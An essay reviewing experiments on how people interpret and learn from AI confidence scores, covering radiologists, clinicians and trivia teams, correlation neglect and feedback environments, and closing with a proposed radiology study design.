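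Fregosi and colleagues examined how people use an AI's confidence labels before they have had a chance to learn about them. Their 184 participants answered 20 logic puzzles, saw an AI's answer marked with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own. The AI was right on half the puzzles. On eight of the 20, the label was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one. On seven, the labels were reversed.

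Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with fitting labels but by only 2 points on those with misleading ones. Most people would have solved only about a quarter of the puzzles alone, so they had little to lose by following a confident AI. They mostly took the labels at face value. An index of how often people rejected correct advice after a wrong first answer was about 11 times as high when the AI's confidence was low as when it was high.

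Fregosi and colleagues call the fitting labels calibrated and the misleading ones miscalibrated, but all participants saw the same AI. It gave eight fitting labels and seven misleading ones, so its high and low labels were nearly useless overall. The experiment is better evidence of what people first assume about confidence than of how they would treat calibrated and miscalibrated systems after using each for a while.

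### Telling people that a score is biased

A manufacturer could tell users about a score's bias instead of waiting for them to discover it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this in two experiments with 126 people each. Participants decided whether each photograph came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco, saw an AI's answer and confidence score, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average score was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. People working alone were right on about 65% of the photographs.

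Everyone saw 10 practice photographs and then 30 more without feedback. In the first experiment, the practice had no feedback either. In the second, people learned the right answer after each practice photograph and their overall results at the end. Before starting, they also read a statement that the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident.

Without this help, only 29% of people with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one chose the correct description of its bias from the three descriptions. Random guessing would have given 33%. Most people thought the biased scores were appropriate. With the help, 76% and 74% chose correctly, but their decisions hardly improved.

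| Average score of the AI | Advice adopted, no help | Advice adopted, with help | Gain in accuracy, no help | Gain in accuracy, with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40% | 45% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 59% | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 70% | 46% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

People who knew that the AI was overconfident went from following it too much to following it too little. It was as accurate as the calibrated AI, so they should have followed its advice about as often. They also came to trust its answers less, although only its scores were misleading. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge an overconfident system as they would an arrogant colleague.

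The wording of the statement is another possible explanation. To illustrate overconfidence, it described an AI that gave confidence scores of 90% and was right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points. The real gap was 10 points. Someone who subtracted 20 points from the AI's average score of 80% would expect it to be right only 60% of the time, and might sensibly prefer their own answer. But this can't explain the result for the group whose AI was underconfident. Their statement also illustrated a gap of 20 points, which should have made them trust the AI more than its accuracy justified, yet their adoption rate barely changed.

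Ten practice photographs were also far too few to reveal the size of the bias. Even if the AI had been right 80% of the time, as its scores indicated, there was about a one in three chance that it would get seven or fewer of the ten right. An ideal observer would need about 84 cases to distinguish 70% from 80% accuracy by two standard errors. People must therefore have recognized the bias mainly from the statement. They did not know how large it was, so a hospital should tell doctors "answers marked 80% are right 70% of the time" rather than "this system is overconfident".

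### A score can change the user's own confidence

The doctor's own impression is supposed to be a separate cue, but seeing AI scores may alter it. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people predicted from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They did 40 cases alone, 40 with an AI and another 40 alone, and stated their confidence each time. The AI was right on 80% of its cases, and its confidence scores averaged 80.4%. People were right about 64% of the time when working alone, and their accuracy did not change significantly from stage to stage.

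People's average confidence in their own answers moved closer to the AI's average confidence score while they worked with it, and some of this change persisted after they stopped. Their confidence rose if it had started below the AI's average and fell if it had started above. The effect did not detectably differ between people who took the AI's advice, pooled their answers with it or only watched it decide. Seeing the right answer after every case weakened the effect, and in the third stage people who got this feedback were not significantly closer to the AI's average than they had been at the start.

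This could undermine a sensible way of using a score. Suppose a doctor compares the AI's score with their own confidence and follows whichever opinion has the higher number. If the doctor is right 64% of the time but has come to feel 75% sure, they will reject an AI answer marked 70% when they should accept it. In the stage with the AI, 201 of the 270 people were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving their confidence closer to the AI's made their calibration worse. Among people who used the AI as an advisor, those with worse calibration more often kept a wrong answer when the AI was right.

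No group did all three stages without an AI, which leaves a gap in the evidence for a lasting effect. People who begin with unusually high or low confidence may drift toward the middle with practice anyway. Li and colleagues also report that self-confidence and accuracy were weakly correlated across people at first (.17) and essentially uncorrelated later (.06 and .03). With 270 people, each correlation has a standard error of about .06, so the decline could easily be due to chance.

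The measure also compares averages, so a doctor's overall confidence could come to match the AI's even if the two were still confident about different patients. The experiment therefore shows that people's confidence in their own opinions changed, but not that the two cues became more redundant.

### Beliefs that stay still

The smooth learning curves in Li and Steyvers's experiment come from averaging many people. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, looked at individuals and found that most of the time their beliefs did not visibly change. They reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used an AI assistant for 10 trials on each of three tasks, 7,200 trials in total. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes the tasks, which were finding grammatical errors, planning a one-day trip and answering questions about pictures.

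On each trial, people saw the AI's answer, decided whether to use it and learned whether it was right. They then used a slider from 0 to 100 to report how likely the AI was to be right in future. People left the slider where it was after 67.3% of trials, and after 76.4% they moved it by less than five points or not at all.

Biswas and colleagues compared these changes with those implied by Bayes' theorem. Over all trials, the slope relating the two was .49, which suggests that people responded about half as strongly as they should have. On trials where people moved the slider, the slope was .95. People may therefore often report no change and otherwise make changes of about the right size, rather than learning too little from every outcome, as is usually assumed.

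The second slope should be read with caution because it leaves out the trials on which people responded least. Someone who leaves the slider in place may also still have changed their belief. Suppose someone thinks the AI is right 70% of the time and holds this belief as firmly as if they had already seen ten cases. A right answer should raise it to 73%, and a wrong answer should lower it to 64%. After ten more cases, a right answer should add only about one point. Many people wouldn't bother to move a slider for so small a change.

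Some people seem to have missed information that mattered. Those who never moved the slider in 30 trials started about 30 points from the AI's real accuracy, as did everyone else. By the end of a task they were still about 30 points off, while the others had reduced the gap to 21. The feedback they received was no less surprising. Neither knowledge of AI nor a general tendency to trust automation predicted which sequences of ten reports would stay the same throughout.

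People were more likely to move the slider when an outcome was far from what they expected. A doctor who trusts an AI might therefore learn little from a long run of right answers, then revise their opinion after one surprising mistake. But this experiment measured belief in the AI's overall accuracy, and the design Biswas and colleagues describe included no confidence score, so it can't show whether people update what they think "90%" means in the same uneven way.

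### Combining an AI's answer with one's own judgment

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, gave people a useful cue of their own as well as an AI's opinion. (DGP stands for data-generating process, here the way the advice comes about.) In each of 160 rounds, 377 people looked at a photograph of a face and estimated the chance that the person pictured was over 21. An AI then announced either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and people could revise their estimate. The data contain 60,252 pairs of estimates, excluding a few rounds that ran out of time.

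If an estimate above 50% counts as the answer "over 21", people were right 61.8% of the time before the advice and 66.2% after it, while the AI was right 76.3% of the time. People gained 4.4 percentage points but could have gained 14.5 by copying every recommendation. Only 6.6% of them ended up more accurate than the AI.

How much people changed their estimates depended on where they started. When the first estimate was 10% or lower and the AI favoured "over 21", the average estimate rose from 2.5% to 31.8%. When the first estimate was between 40% and 50%, the same advice raised the average by only about 8 points. People who were already fairly sure of the AI's answer hardly changed their estimates.

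By Bayes' theorem, participants should have done nearly the reverse. The AI classified 83% of the people who were over 21 as "over 21", along with 30% of those who were not, so this advice should multiply the odds by .83/.30, or about 2.8. If the AI's errors are unrelated to the participant's, an estimate of 2.5% should rise to about 7%, and an estimate of 45% should rise to about 69%. By this standard, participants moved 25 points too far from the first estimate and 16 points too little from the second.

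The large movements may still have been sensible. People who were right 62% of the time could not have been justified in all their extreme estimates, and contradictory advice was a good reason to doubt those estimates. The small movements from the middle are harder to defend, since an unsure person has little to lose by following a more accurate advisor. People seem to have stopped thinking about the advice once it agreed with them, even when it should have made them considerably more sure.

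Half of the participants were also told that the AI was right about 76% of the time and better than most people. In every round, they saw its separate accuracy rates for people over and under 21 alongside its advice. They were no more accurate after advice than the participants who weren't given this information. At the end, they estimated the AI's overall accuracy at 68% on average, and the others estimated it at 67%.

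Task information did poorly here, although it had improved people's use of automated aids in earlier lens-model research, possibly because people had to compare the AI's accuracy with their own without being told how often they themselves were right. The rates were also hard to apply because they described how often the AI gave each answer for a known age, while participants needed the chance of each age given the AI's answer.

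Accuracy did not change significantly over the 160 rounds. People weren't told anyone's age between photographs, so the result isn't evidence against learning from outcomes. The experiment suggests that people underuse good AI advice when they have their own opinion. But it used a verbal recommendation rather than a score, and because there was only one advisor, it could not distinguish flattened weights from a general discounting of advice.

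### How the laboratory predictions have fared

The experiments support several predictions about how people read a score, but hardly touch those about how they weigh it against other evidence.

| Prediction from cue learning | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People first assume that higher scores mean safer answers | Supported | They began near face value for high scores, and most thought biased scores were appropriate |
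| People use a score well when it is the only useful cue | Supported | Average cut-offs were close to the best ones |
| People can learn to correct a shifted score from outcomes | Supported for large shifts | Nobody gave people enough outcomes to learn a ten-point bias |
| A reversed score is much harder to learn than a shifted one | Supported | 44% failed, against less than 15% |
| A score that is least reliable at the top is the hardest to learn | Untested | No experiment included such a score |
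| Telling people about a score replaces the need to learn from outcomes | Contradicted so far | People could name the bias but made no better decisions |
| People give a good score too little weight beside weaker cues | Untested | The dot experiment had no other useful cue |
| Experts learn slowly about a new score, and trainees who start with one learn less about the case | Untested | No experiment varied which cue people learned first |
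| People adjust only partly when a score means different things in different contexts | Mostly untested | Distrust spread between kinds of question in the trivia and maths experiment, but the AI's failures were temporary |

Further experiments could change the conclusion about the effect of telling people about a score. Steinmann's students used difficult rules well after receiving precise statistical information, while the people judging city photographs learned only the direction of the bias. The people judging faces received precise figures about the AI's answers but had no score to correct. A fairer test would show people a biased score together with its measured accuracy at each level.

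Two modest changes to the dot experiment would let it test for flattened weights. First, one colour would have slightly more dots than the others, so that the dots themselves gave people useful evidence. Second, the average log-odds of right and wrong answers would be about .4 units apart instead of 2, which would lower the score's correlation with accuracy from .89 to about .37, close to that of the calibrated score in the earlier example. The experimenter could then vary the dots and the score separately and compare how far each moved people's judgments with how far it should have.

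## Professionals using AI, and how laboratory conditions differ from work

The people in Li and Steyvers's dot experiment had only the AI's score to go on, but a radiologist also has an image, years of training and often the patient's history. Experiments with radiologists can therefore test how much weight people give a score when they have other good evidence.

### Radiologists and an AI that outperformed most of them

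Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to diagnose past patients from chest X-rays. The details below come from the paper's November 2025 revision. The 324 patients came from Stanford's health system. Most of the radiologists worked for companies that read X-rays remotely for American hospitals, and 33 worked for a Vietnamese hospital group. About 60% had used AI tools for radiology before.

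The AI, a neural network called CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and used only the image. It gave a separate probability for each condition on a list, such as 30% for airspace opacity (a cloudy area that may be fluid, pus or blood). Radiologists gave their own probability for each condition with a slider, and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Agarwal and colleagues varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's history.

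Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists served as the right answer. On the two main conditions in the analysis, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants. An ideal combination of the AI's probability and a radiologist's own would have been more accurate than 86% of them.

Seeing the AI's probabilities brought the radiologists' own probabilities about 18% closer to the AI's, but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the patient's history reduced their error by 4%. The AI's average effect was near zero because radiologists improved when it gave a condition a probability near zero, but got worse when it gave one in the middle of the range. Extra information can't make an ideal reasoner worse on average, so the radiologists must have been combining the AI's probabilities with their own judgment badly.

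### How much weight the AI received

To measure the weights, Agarwal and colleagues needed each radiologist's opinion of the same patient with and without the AI. Thirty-three radiologists read 60 patients four times each, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. Another 35 read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. The model was:

log-odds after seeing the AI = b × evidence from the AI + d × log-odds from the radiologist's own reading

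The evidence from the AI is the amount by which its probability should change the odds of the condition. An ideal reasoner would count only what the AI adds to their own reading, and would then give both that evidence and their own reading a weight of 1 (b = d = 1). The radiologists' estimated weights were .26 for the AI and .87 for their own reading.

The researchers also compared versions of the model that differed in how the radiologist understood the AI's evidence. The version in which the radiologist treated it as unrelated to their own reading fitted far better than the two that allowed for overlap, with a misfit statistic of 1.6 against 28 and 29. So the radiologists seem to have given the AI too little weight and also to have treated its opinion as independent of their own, although both were based on the same image.

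Flattened weights alone would probably not make the AI's weight this low. If the AI was only moderately better than a typical radiologist, someone who weighted the two equally would still have given it most of the weight it should have had. The estimates look more like egocentric discounting, or favouring one's own opinion. Radiologists who discount the AI this much lose most of its benefit, and Agarwal and colleagues calculated that cases would usually be better left to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone than to a radiologist with the AI.

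The same pattern appears outside radiology. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with 1,229 people, including dermatologists and doctors performing colonoscopies. When the AI disagreed with a person's first answer, the person switched 34% of the time if the AI was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time if the AI was wrong. By these figures, people ended up right in about 52% of disagreements, but would have been right in about 62% if they had always switched.

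### Counting the same evidence twice

*Correlation neglect* is the error of treating overlapping evidence as if it came from separate sources. Two theoretical papers from 2026, *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* and Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, model it by dividing evidence into many small pieces. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's pieces that the person already has. If the person and the AI are equally accurate, Kong and colleagues' model gives the evidence from each the same best weight:

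best weight = 1 / (1 + λ)

Both weights are 1 when there is no overlap, so the evidence is added in full, and one half when the overlap is complete, so two identical opinions count as one.

Suppose 15% of patients have a condition. A doctor looks at an X-ray and puts the chance at 60%, while an equally accurate AI puts it at 30%. The AI's figure is twice the usual rate, so on its own it is evidence for the condition and would multiply the odds by about 2.4. But if the doctor has already used 80% of the AI's evidence, the AI's figure is mostly a lower estimate from the same evidence, so the doctor should lower the 60% estimate.

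| How the doctor uses the AI's 30% | Final probability |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | 60% |
| Allows for the 80% overlap | 49% |
| Treats it as separate evidence with full weight | 78% |
| Treats it as separate evidence with a weight of .26 | 65% |

A doctor who neglects the overlap adjusts their probability in the wrong direction, even while giving the AI very little weight. The radiologists did the same when the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%. Seeing it raised their own probabilities on average, but it would have lowered an ideal reasoner's.

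A misleading score could also produce part of this pattern. The AI's probabilities seem to have been too high, averaging about 30% when the experts judged the two main conditions present in only about 15% of cases. A radiologist who took an inflated 40% at face value would become more suspicious when they should have become less suspicious. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or misunderstood what the AI's probabilities meant. The difference matters because experience with outcomes could correct a misunderstanding without changing how people reason.

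Correlation neglect distorts probabilities much more than it affects yes-or-no answers. In Kong and colleagues' model, if a doctor who is right 80% of the time alone gives the AI full weight, even the most harmful AI would lower the doctor's accuracy only to about 78.6%. In both models, a weak AI can make such a doctor less accurate only if the doctor already has more than half of the AI's evidence. In Kong and colleagues' model, that threshold rises to 87% for a doctor who gives the AI a weight of .26. Discounting the AI therefore reduces the harm from double-counting, and a hospital that taught its doctors to trust a weak AI more, without explaining that its evidence overlaps with theirs, could make them less accurate.

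Kong and colleagues also fitted their model to data from 315 online workers who answered multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot. The workers gave the AI's evidence 28.5% of the weight it deserved. This is close to the radiologists' figure, but the two figures measure different things, because the workers never saw how reliable the chatbot was on each question. Kong and colleagues estimated that reliability by asking the chatbot each question up to 50 times. Without that information, the workers could hardly have given the evidence full weight. The data also ruled out complete correlation neglect among these workers, but the overlap was small, and the data could not show how well they allowed for it.

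### What the radiologists had and had not learned

Before starting, the radiologists read how the AI was built and how its accuracy compared with that of radiologists in earlier research. They saw 50 example X-rays with the AI's output and had to answer questions about the instructions correctly. Agarwal and colleagues do not describe telling the radiologists whether the AI had been right about particular patients. The experiment therefore measured how professionals use a score after a briefing, not how they learn from feedback how useful it is. With feedback over a few hundred cases, the weight of .26 might have risen or stayed the same. Agarwal and colleagues leave training and longer studies to future work, and *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* also leaves open how people might learn about overlap through repeated use.

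*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalysed the radiologists' data for all 15 findings that had AI predictions. Among radiologists who were equally accurate alone, those whose average confidence was closer to their accuracy improved more with the AI. This fits the idea that people need to know their own accuracy to decide when to follow an advisor. However, the association was not statistically significant in several of Martin's checks, including one with a more standard measure of calibration, and it doesn't show that making a radiologist better calibrated would help.

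The gains were also tiny. Average accuracy was 90.09% without the AI and 90.61% with it. These figures look high because the experts judged only about 4% of such findings present, so always answering "absent" would have been right about 96% of the time. Accuracy therefore depends mainly on avoiding false alarms, and is a poor measure of whether radiologists used the score well on patients who were ill.

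### Clinicians reading a missing score

Some systems hide a score when it is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects 259 clinicians in nine American states. Each clinician chose treatments in nine written cases of hospital patients who were short of breath from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or some combination of these. The first three cases came without an AI. For the other six, the AI gave each disease a score from 0 to 100. A random half of the clinicians saw every score. For the rest, a message that the model "defers to you" replaced the wrong scores and a few right ones.

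The results below cover only the diseases for which the system would hide its score.

| | No AI | Wrong score shown | Score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Wrong scores clearly misled the clinicians. Hiding those scores removed the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians seem to have read a missing score as a sign that the disease was absent, although they had all ticked a box confirming that it was not. In cue-learning terms, they treated the missing score as a cue and assumed a meaning for it before they could learn one from outcomes.

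Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used an AI tool at work, but by 2 points among those who had. This could mean that people learn from experience how to treat a missing score. But the clinicians who had used AI were also older and more often physicians, and Jabbour and colleagues did not design the study to compare these groups.

The experiment shows that clinicians respond to wrong scores and to missing ones. It can't show how those responses would change with practice, because six patients are far too few to learn from. The patients without AI always came first, so fatigue or familiarity could explain some of the difference between them and the later patients. The table leaves out every disease for which the AI showed a correct score, so it doesn't show whether the system was useful overall.

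### Trivia players who seldom mentioned confidence

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied experts in a different kind of task. Twenty-three experienced trivia players formed nine teams and competed in 24 matches with help from 16 AI systems. On one type of question, the team agreed on its own answer, then saw two AI teammates' answers, confidence and explanations before giving a final answer. The study recorded 1,440 of these decisions.

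Confidence was a weak predictor of whether a team switched to an AI's answer. One of the researchers noted from video recordings what the players mentioned when they revised a guess. They cited agreement with an AI in 55% of decisions and their own knowledge in 35%, but an AI's confidence in only 2%. When they followed confidence, they were right 52% of the time.

The players' apparent underuse of the confidence scores fits flattening or discounting, but the scores were probably not very informative, because different people had built the 16 systems and each system's confidence meant something different. In one match, a system was 93% confident that the element midway between boron and fluorine was carbon, while another was 87% confident of the right answer, nitrogen. A good learner would give little weight to a comparison between such scores. To use them well, players would have had to learn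 what each system's "90%" meant, which is a configural problem with 16 contexts.

The teams did learn which systems to trust, which was a simpler task. When their two AI teammates disagreed, teams chose the right one 27% of the time early on and 75% later. Some of that improvement may have come from weaker teams being eliminated, because the later rounds were playoffs. Teams also tended to draft the more accurate systems, though nobody had told them how accurate each one was.

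The study observed experts who cared about winning and who found out how their AI teammates performed. But Gor and colleagues did not vary the confidence scores experimentally, so they can't separate the effect of a score from that of the explanation beside it or the difficulty of the question. Players may also have noticed scores without mentioning them, and each session lasted only about two hours.

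### Sampling situations as well as people

Brunswik's principle of *representative design* holds that researchers should sample situations as carefully as they sample people, so that the cases in an experiment resemble those people meet outside it. If an experimenter makes two cues independent when they normally occur together, the results may not apply to ordinary work. The nurses who judged risk less well in physical simulations than on paper illustrate the problem.

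The radiology experiment comes closest to this ideal. It used real patients, a real AI system and an interface like those that radiologists normally use, so the information in the image and the AI's score overlapped as it would at work. Jabbour and colleagues also used real patients, but chose half of the AI cases because the AI had made a potentially harmful error on them. A clinician who relied on its scores as much as would be sensible in a hospital would therefore look too trusting. The trivia questions were meant to be hard for both people and AI, which made cooperation more valuable than it might be elsewhere.

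Studies of learning need representative feedback as well as representative cases. Robin Hogarth, who co-wrote an analysis pooling five decades of lens-model studies, distinguished between *kind* and *wicked* learning environments. In kind environments, people see outcomes that accurately reflect the quality of their judgments, while in wicked ones the outcomes are missing, late or misleading. The dot experiment was a very kind environment because it gave immediate feedback.

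Radiology can be a wicked learning environment, in which missing feedback makes an inaccurate confidence score look accurate. Suppose an AI marks 100 wrists "no fracture, 90%", but 30 of them are broken. If only 10 of those 30 patients come back in pain, the doctor learns of 10 errors and concludes that the score was right 90% of the time. More cases with the same gap in feedback would make the doctor more confident in that mistaken conclusion. Agarwal and colleagues describe a similar obstacle in chest medicine, where tests don't always exist and those that do are mostly given to patients whose radiologist recommended one.

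### From the laboratory to work

The table compares laboratory experiments with ordinary work. Its last column refers to the studies of radiologists, clinicians and trivia players.

| At work, compared with the laboratory | Likely effect | Did these studies test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer cases at some score levels | People keep their first reading of those scores for longer | No |
| Outcomes late, missing or selective | Slower learning, and false lessons when outcomes are selective | No |
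| More cues, which overlap | Weights fit the task less well, and people count evidence twice | Yes for use, no for learning |
| Higher stakes | Unclear, but cut-offs may change more than weights | Only a small cash bonus |
| The AI system changes | Old weights persist after the score's meaning has changed | No |
| More time per case | Less flattening, but perhaps more discounting | Recorded but not varied |
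| Confidence expressed in words | Style and detail compete with the stated confidence | Partly, through explanations |

Agarwal and colleagues' experiment included 324 patients, but too few had AI probabilities above 80% to measure performance in that range precisely. A single radiologist will have even more trouble learning what such scores mean. If high scores are also the ones that prompt treatment, radiologists will have the least evidence about the cases that matter most.

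The evidence for the effect of extra cues is stronger than for most other entries in the table. The pooled lens-model studies support it, and the radiology experiment directly measured the resulting double-counting. Whether practice reduces double-counting is less clear, because there was little pooled evidence on learning from redundant cues.

Agarwal and colleagues offered some radiologists a chance to win $120 for accurate answers, which did not significantly change the AI's effects. This is weak evidence about real stakes, because a bonus is a poor substitute for responsibility for a patient. They also found that the typical radiologist treated a false alarm as half as bad as a missed condition. Someone with that view should recommend treatment whenever the chance of the condition exceeds one third. If fear of a lawsuit made misses seem even worse, that threshold would fall, but the radiologist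 should still give the AI the same weight when judging the chance of the condition.

A changing system could prevent learning altogether. If the supplier updates the system every six months, a doctor who finds out the outcomes of three cases a week may see the meaning of the scores change before learning the outcomes of 20 cases at each of five score levels. A small update might do no harm, because much of what the doctor had learned would still be true. The nurses who had to relearn three reversed cues faced a far larger change, though they had immediate feedback.

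The radiologists also spent much longer on each patient (about 2.8 minutes) than participants in the dot experiment spent on each trial (about 11 seconds). In an earlier experiment, time pressure made people weight unequal cues more equally, so longer consideration might reduce flattening. But a radiologist who has studied an image for two minutes has a firmer opinion of it, and people take less advice once they have formed an opinion. Agarwal and colleagues recorded time but didn't vary it, so their data can't separate these effects. They also found that the AI made radiologists about 4% slower.

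Chatbots often express confidence in sentences instead of numbers. "I'm fairly sure" could mean 60% to one reader and 90% to another, and a person can't easily keep track of how often it turns out to be right. The surrounding text also provides cues. In the trivia study, answers were more likely to be right when the explanation showed a better understanding of the question, but players tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or repeated the question's wording. If such features draw attention as conspicuous cues do in the laboratory, people will learn less about the stated confidence. The trivia systems displayed a number beside each explanation, so the study doesn't show what happens when confidence is expressed in words.

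These differences mostly suggest that people at work learn how useful a score is more slowly than people in the laboratory, and that some never learn it. The main exception is prior knowledge, since a radiologist already knows what the image cues mean, while most laboratory participants have to learn every cue.

### A study that could settle the matter

A decisive study would combine the radiologists' realistic cases with the feedback of a cue-learning experiment. It could use past patients' cases, so that researchers could control when the radiologists learned the right diagnosis without affecting anyone's care. Each radiologist would give a probability before seeing the AI's score and another afterward. They would read 300 cases in a learning stage with feedback, then 100 in a test stage without it.

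In a new experiment, half the radiologists would work with an AI clearly more accurate than they were, and half with one clearly less accurate. This would separate two explanations that the existing experiment can't fully distinguish. Flattening predicts that radiologists will give too little weight to the better AI and too much to the worse one, while egocentric discounting predicts that they will give too little to both.

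Within each half, the researchers would randomly assign one of four kinds of information:

- the right diagnosis after every patient
- the right diagnosis a month later, and only for patients whom the radiologist had referred for follow-up
- no diagnoses, but a table of how often the AI had been right at each score level
- neither diagnoses nor a table

Comparing the first and last groups would show whether radiologists can learn from outcomes how informative a score is. The second group would show how much of this they still learn under ordinary working conditions, and the third would show whether a hospital could tell its doctors this instead of having them learn it from outcomes.

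About 200 radiologists would be enough for the study, slightly fewer than Agarwal and colleagues recruited. Suppose the AI's evidence varies from patient to patient with a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds and correlates .5 with the radiologist's own, and that final answers vary around each person's rule with a standard deviation of 1. A test stage of 100 patients would then measure one radiologist's weight on the AI with a standard error of about .08, enough to tell a weight of .26 from one of .50. If weights vary between radiologists with a standard deviation of .25, then with 50 radiologists per kind of information, an average difference of .10 between kinds would be about two standard errors. Each radiologist would work for about 19 hours, and at $10 a patient the readings would cost about $800,000.

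Two additions would test other laboratory predictions. Some radiologists could assess their first 150 patients without the AI, to see whether established cues block learning about a new score. After the test stage, the researchers could lower the AI's accuracy at its highest scores without telling the radiologists, then restore the feedback and count how many patients the radiologists assess before they stop trusting those scores.
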